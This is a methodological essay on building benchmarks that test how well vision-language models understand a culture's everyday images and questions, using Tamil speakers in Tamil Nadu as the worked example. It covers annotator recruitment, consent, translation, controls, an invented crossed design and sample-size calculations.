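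C³B also covers several languages, but it tests them by having models translate dialogue from Japanese comics into English, German, Russian, Spanish and Thai. Qwen2.5-VL did best in all five, but translating a line of dialogue well doesn't show that the model could answer a question in Thai about the scene.

The missing languages matter a great deal for social norms. An English question about the four fish tests whether a model has learned a fact about Japanese. A Japanese speaker would ask in Japanese, perhaps with honorifics that show how formal the occasion is, and the model might give different advice. NormViz also covers Kenya and Indonesia, but its scores there apply only to people who ask in English.

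## What would a sound test of culturally grounded visual understanding require?

To test whether a VLM can answer the everyday questions that Tamil speakers in Tamil Nadu would ask about their own photographs, for example, a team would need local pictures, questions from local people, a comparison set from elsewhere, and enough items to tell a real difference from chance. Most of this is feasible. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MMAC*, carried out many of these steps for eight Asian countries and ten languages, and their benchmark has 27,000 text, picture and speech questions.

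### Whose knowledge, and of what kind

"Tamil culture" is too vague to test, because it could mean the culture of office workers in Chennai, farmers in the Kaveri delta or Tamil speakers in Singapore. "Adults who live in Tamil Nadu and speak Tamil at home" is more useful, especially with target shares for age, sex, and city or village. This definition prevents one group's knowledge from being treated as everyone's, but the score would not apply to Tamil speakers in Sri Lanka.

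Zheng and colleagues required annotators to have lived in their country for more than ten years. But all 26 were aged 18 to 35, 20 were men, and all had a background in language or speech technology. The team for India was two men, and a 60-year-old woman in an Indian village might choose quite different things to ask about.

The team also has to decide what kind of knowledge to test. *Evaluating Visual and Cultural Interpretation* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2024) separates two kinds in K-Viscuit, a test of Korean culture with 657 questions on 237 pictures. One question per picture asks what something is, and the others ask the model to apply cultural knowledge. Most models did better on the second kind, which is supposed to be deeper. LLaVA-1.6-7B, for example, scored 50% on recognition and 60% on application. The application questions are about one and a half times as long, so their wording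 may give more clues. The team shouldn't assume that deeper questions are harder, and should check by testing people and by testing models with the picture removed.

### Pictures, consent and pay

Local people should photograph the things they would actually ask about, even ordinary ones. This keeps famous temples from dominating the test, and new photographs are less likely to be in a model's training data. Taking photographs is slower than searching the web, however. Zheng and colleagues instead collected openly licensed images from the web, using at least 56 search terms per theme. Either way, the team should limit how often one object appears. For K-Viscuit, Park and colleagues allowed each object at most twice in a category.

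Romero and colleagues asked CVQA contributors whether they would allow research or commercial use of their own photographs, and removed metadata about the place and device. The photographer's permission doesn't mean that the people in the picture agree, or that a community wants outsiders to see a particular ritual. The team should also ask those people and the community, explain in Tamil that companies may use the pictures, and let people withdraw before publication. It will lose some good pictures this way, particularly of crowds.

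CVQA rewarded contributors with co-authorship, which is valuable to a researcher but not to most market traders. K-Viscuit paid people $5 for a 20-minute survey, or $15 an hour. Paying by the hour also gives writers less reason to rush than paying by the question.

### Questions in Tamil, then in English

Tamil speakers should write the questions in Tamil, so that the topics and wording don't come from English. This costs more than translation, and writers will differ in how hard they make their questions. Using many writers and limiting each to perhaps 50 questions keeps one person's habits from affecting the whole test.

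Zheng and colleagues added a useful step by having writers record the facts needed for each answer and someone from another country check that those facts were enough to reach it. This exposes questions that seem clear only because the writer knows something unstated. Two annotators reviewed every question, and a local linguist settled disagreements. The annotators' agreement ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the national sets, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

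A translator then writes an English version of each question, and a second person checks it. The team needs the English version to measure a language gap on the same pictures. In *MMAC*, 61% of the translation problems involved cultural terms with no direct English equivalent, which the teams spelled in Roman letters. Using a single reviewer per item, as in *HinTel-AlignBench*, is cheaper, but nobody catches that reviewer's mistakes.

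Machine translation is a risky way to produce a test in another language. When Park and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to translate K-Viscuit into Korean, GPT-4o's score fell from 89.5% to 76.6%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell only from 81.6% to 80.8%. GPT-4o may be worse than Gemini at Korean or more affected by bad translations, and a hand-checked version would help show which.

Parallel versions also show whether a model contradicts itself. On Singapore's picture questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the same option in English and Malay 64% of the time. No model gave the same answer in English, Malay, Chinese and Tamil more than 45% of the time.

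### Controls and scoring

The easiest control is to withhold the picture. Zheng and colleagues had annotators try each picture question without the picture, then rewrote or dropped the questions that people could still answer. The team should repeat the check with models, which may answer from clues that people miss.

Another control, as in *BLEnD-Vis*, replaces the picture with words to separate recognising a thing from knowing about it. One *MMAC* question shows a tourist attraction and asks for the local specialities of its city. The text version names the attraction, West Lake in Hangzhou. This control requires one extra version of each question.

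The picture can also cause errors after the model has recognised it. Zheng and colleagues took 200 questions that a model had answered correctly when asked in text but with made-up facts when shown the picture. They had the model describe the picture, then removed the picture and had the model continue from its description. This time it got 77 right. Some of this gain may be luck, because the model had failed all 200 questions to begin with and its score could only rise. A simpler check is to add a correct description beside the picture, which raised scores by an average of 9 points in Yerukola and colleagues' tests of social norms.

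The team should accept every answer that local people consider correct, including dialect words. Multiple choice is easy to score but hides lucky guesses, so a sample of questions should also require an explanation. In *MMAC*, the leading closed models gave explanations that left out or contradicted the necessary facts for 5 to 20% of their correct answers. Three LLM judges assessed the explanations by majority vote, and they agreed closely with people in English. On Tamil answers, all three judges agreed only 72% of the time, so the researchers asked for explanations in English. A test of Tamil needs explanations in Tamil, so the team would have to pay Tamil speakers to grade them.

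### A crossed design with invented numbers

To separate the effect of the language from that of the pictures, the team needs to test all four combinations of the two. Suppose it has 1,000 pictures from Tamil Nadu and 1,000 from Ireland, with one four-option question per picture, asked in both Tamil and English. All the scores below are invented.

| | English | Tamil | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
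| Irish pictures | 84% | 76% | 8 |
| Tamil Nadu pictures | 70% | 68% | 2 |
| **Picture gap** | **14** | **8** | |

- **Language effect:** the average of the two language gaps, (8 + 2) / 2 = 5 points.
- **Picture effect:** the average of the two picture gaps, (14 + 8) / 2 = 11 points.
- **Interaction:** the difference between the two language gaps, 8 − 2 = 6 points.

The interaction means that switching to Tamil lowers the model's score by 6 points less on the Tamil Nadu pictures than on the Irish ones. The model may retrieve knowledge about Tamil Nadu more easily in Tamil.

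But translation could produce the same pattern. Suppose people wrote the Irish questions in English and had them translated into Tamil, and wrote the Tamil Nadu questions in Tamil and had them translated into English. If the model's true score is 5 points higher in English on both sets, and translation lowers scores by 3 points, the measured gap is 5 + 3 = 8 points on the Irish pictures and 5 − 3 = 2 on the Tamil Nadu pictures. To rule this out, the team could write half of each set in Tamil first and half in English first. That weakens the principle of writing local questions in the local language, so bilingual residents of Tamil Nadu should write the English-first half of the Tamil Nadu set.

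### When a picture effect is cultural

The 11-point picture effect could arise simply because the Tamil Nadu questions are harder. The team can check this by giving both sets of questions to people from Tamil Nadu who didn't write any of them.

| Answering in Tamil | Irish pictures | Tamil Nadu pictures | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 76% | 68% | −8 |
| Local people, outcome A | 92% | 80% | −12 |
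| Local people, outcome B | 85% | 93% | +8 |

In outcome A, local people also do worse on the pictures from their own state. Those questions are hard for everyone, so the model's 8-point drop isn't evidence of a cultural gap. In outcome B, the model does worse on the questions that local people find easier. It trails them by 9 points on the Irish pictures and 25 on the local ones, which is much better evidence that it lacks local knowledge.

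Percentages near 100 can't differ much, so subtracting them gives only an approximate result. A better method is to compare pairs of local and Irish questions that local people answer about equally well, though some questions will have no match and will have to be dropped.

Ananthram and colleagues used all four combinations for Western and East Asian pictures, but in their question-answering test most of the Western questions came from one dataset and the East Asian questions came from another, CVQA. Different people wrote the two sets under different rules, so part of the Western advantage may come from easier questions. The national sets in *MMAC* have the same problem. Models scored highest on the Korean set, but each of the eight teams wrote its own questions, and the share that needs several steps of reasoning ranges from 53% to 98% across sets.

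Another check is to give the questions to people from outside the culture. On 50 K-Viscuit questions, 20 Koreans averaged 80.2% and 14 non-Koreans averaged 47.0%. The 33-point difference is good evidence that the questions need Korean knowledge, and the Koreans' score shows that most aren't too obscure for ordinary Koreans. At K-Viscuit's rate of $5 for 20 minutes, having five people answer each of 2,000 questions would cost about $1,000, assuming each person answers 50 questions in that time. Finding respondents who match the population, including people who rarely use the internet, would cost more.

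Human scores also depend on how people take the test. *HumanVQA* checked 101 reports on VQA benchmarks and found that 52 had no human score. Only one stated a time limit. In its own experiment, average human accuracy was 66.9% when people saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first score and only 6 beat the second. *HumanVQA* recommends the second procedure, with the same answer options for people and models. People should also be able to zoom in on small details.

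### How many questions

A score from a limited number of questions has random error. If a model's accuracy is *p* on *n* independent questions, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 60% accuracy on 200 questions, about the size of CVQA's smallest sets, the margin is about 7 percentage points either way.

A comparison needs more questions. The usual standard is 80% power, which means that the test would detect a real difference of the chosen size four times out of five. If two groups of questions are separate, as with local and non-local pictures, the number needed in each group is about

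*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *d*²

where *d* is the difference and 7.85 comes from the 95% and 80% standards. For scores of 60% and 55%, this gives about 1,500 questions per group.

A test with parallel questions needs fewer of them, because both versions share the same picture and difficulty. The gap depends only on questions the model gets right in one language and wrong in the other. Suppose these make up 20% of the total, with 12.5% right only in English and 7.5% right only in Tamil, a difference of 5 points. The formula becomes *n* = 7.85 × 0.20 / 0.05², or about 630 paired questions. With 200 pairs, the test would reliably detect a gap of about 9 points but could easily miss one of 5.

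An interaction is harder to detect because it is a difference between two gaps, each with its own error. At the same rate of disagreement, detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 1,260 paired questions in each picture set. In the invented example, with 1,000 questions per set, the language effect is 5 points with a margin of error of about 2, and the interaction is 6 points with a margin of about 4. With 300 questions per set, the interaction's margin would be about 7 points, so the team couldn't distinguish the interaction from zero.

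The same reasoning applies to comparisons between models. Miller (*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, 2024) calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes about 970 questions, under fairly favourable assumptions. Chandrahas (*evalci*, 2026) retested a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Even with 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models could have been chance after he corrected for making 36 comparisons. The models' answers to individual questions weren't public, so he couldn't use a paired test, which might have confirmed more of the gaps.

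Adding questions reduces random error but not systematic error. In *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning*, all 48 drops from English to an Indian language were statistically significant in a paired test, but translation and marking errors accounted for part of them.

### Questions that share a picture or a source

These formulas assume that each question provides separate evidence, but six questions about one photograph don't. A model that doesn't recognise the festival in the photograph may get all six wrong, so the team learns less from those answers than it would from six answers about different photographs.

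Translations of one question have the same problem. MGSM's 2,500 mathematics questions are 250 problems, each in ten languages. Miller found that treating the questions as independent gave a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of 0.86 points, while allowing for the shared problems raised it to 1.62. The 2,500 questions were therefore about as informative as 700 independent ones.

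The loss is commonly approximated by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of questions in each group and *r* is the correlation between their results. Miller's figures imply an *r* of about 0.28. Faraz and colleagues ask 636 English questions about the 106 parallel pictures in IndicVisionBench, six per picture. If the results were equally correlated, those questions would be worth about 260 independent ones. Likewise, the 27,000 questions in *MMAC* include only about 8,000 separate ones, and the rest are translations or spoken versions.

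Sharing questions across languages makes paired tests between them more efficient, but counting each translation as a new question gives the wrong margin of error. The team can instead draw random samples of whole pictures, with all their questions and translations, and see how much the result varies. Chandrahas provides free software for this and for paired tests. This correction is often missing in practice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which typical standard errors for language-model tests were 40 to 60% too small.

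For a fixed number of questions, asking one about each of 1,000 pictures is therefore better than asking five about each of 200, although it requires more photographs and permissions.

### Private questions and renewal

To keep developers from training on the test, the team could publish about a tenth of the questions as examples and keep the rest private. Outsiders can't check the private questions for mistakes, so independent Tamil speakers should be able to inspect them under an agreement. Testing a closed model also sends the questions to the company that runs it, so the team needs the company to promise not to store or train on them.

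Bagheri Nezhad recommends numbered versions of a benchmark and regular updates, with new checks by the community, because customs and well-known people change. The benchmark's developers might replace a quarter of the questions each year and keep the rest to compare scores over time. If a model does much better on old questions than on new ones that local people find equally hard, the old ones were probably in its training data.

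### What to report

A reader should be able to find the following in any report on such a test:

- **People:** who the test represents, who wrote and checked the questions, their pay, and which dialects and groups are missing.
- **Pictures:** who took them, what permission they and the people shown gave, and which pictures were already online.
- **Text:** which language each question started in, who translated it and how many people checked the result.
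- **Size:** the number of separate pictures and questions, before counting translations.
- **Scores:** results for each language and picture set, with margins that allow for shared pictures, and the model's exact version and test date.
- **Controls:** the no-image score, the share of unusable replies, and agreement between the judge and native speakers in each language.
- **Local human score:** the number of people, how the team found them, what they could look up, and how long they saw each picture.
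- **Individual answers:** every model's result on every question, with private questions identified only by number.

The human items largely follow *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks. Under that standard, developers who have no human score should also explain why.

### Choosing an existing benchmark

Few teams can build all this, and an existing benchmark is often good enough if its purpose matches theirs.

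| Purpose | Reasonable choice | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge of one country | CVQA's set for that country and language | Usually 200 to 300 questions, so only large differences count |
| African languages, typed or spoken | Afri-MCQA | Use the free-text scores as well as multiple choice |
| Indian states | IndicVisionBench's short answers | Mostly English; compare with the no-image scores |
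| Language gap in Hindi or Telugu | The exam questions in *HinTel-AlignBench* | Science, not culture |
| Reading Indian scripts | Sarvam AI's text samples | The company also tested its own model |
| The same question as text, picture and speech | *MMAC* | Don't compare countries |
| Social norms | NormViz | English only |
| First check of a rarely tested language | MVL-SIB | A pass shows very little |

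An organization with a particular use for a model should also collect its own questions. If a hospital in Chennai wants a model to explain photographs of medicine packets, 200 real questions from its patients, collected with their consent, will be more useful than any score in the table. Two hundred questions are too few to separate two similar models, but enough to show that a model fails half the time.
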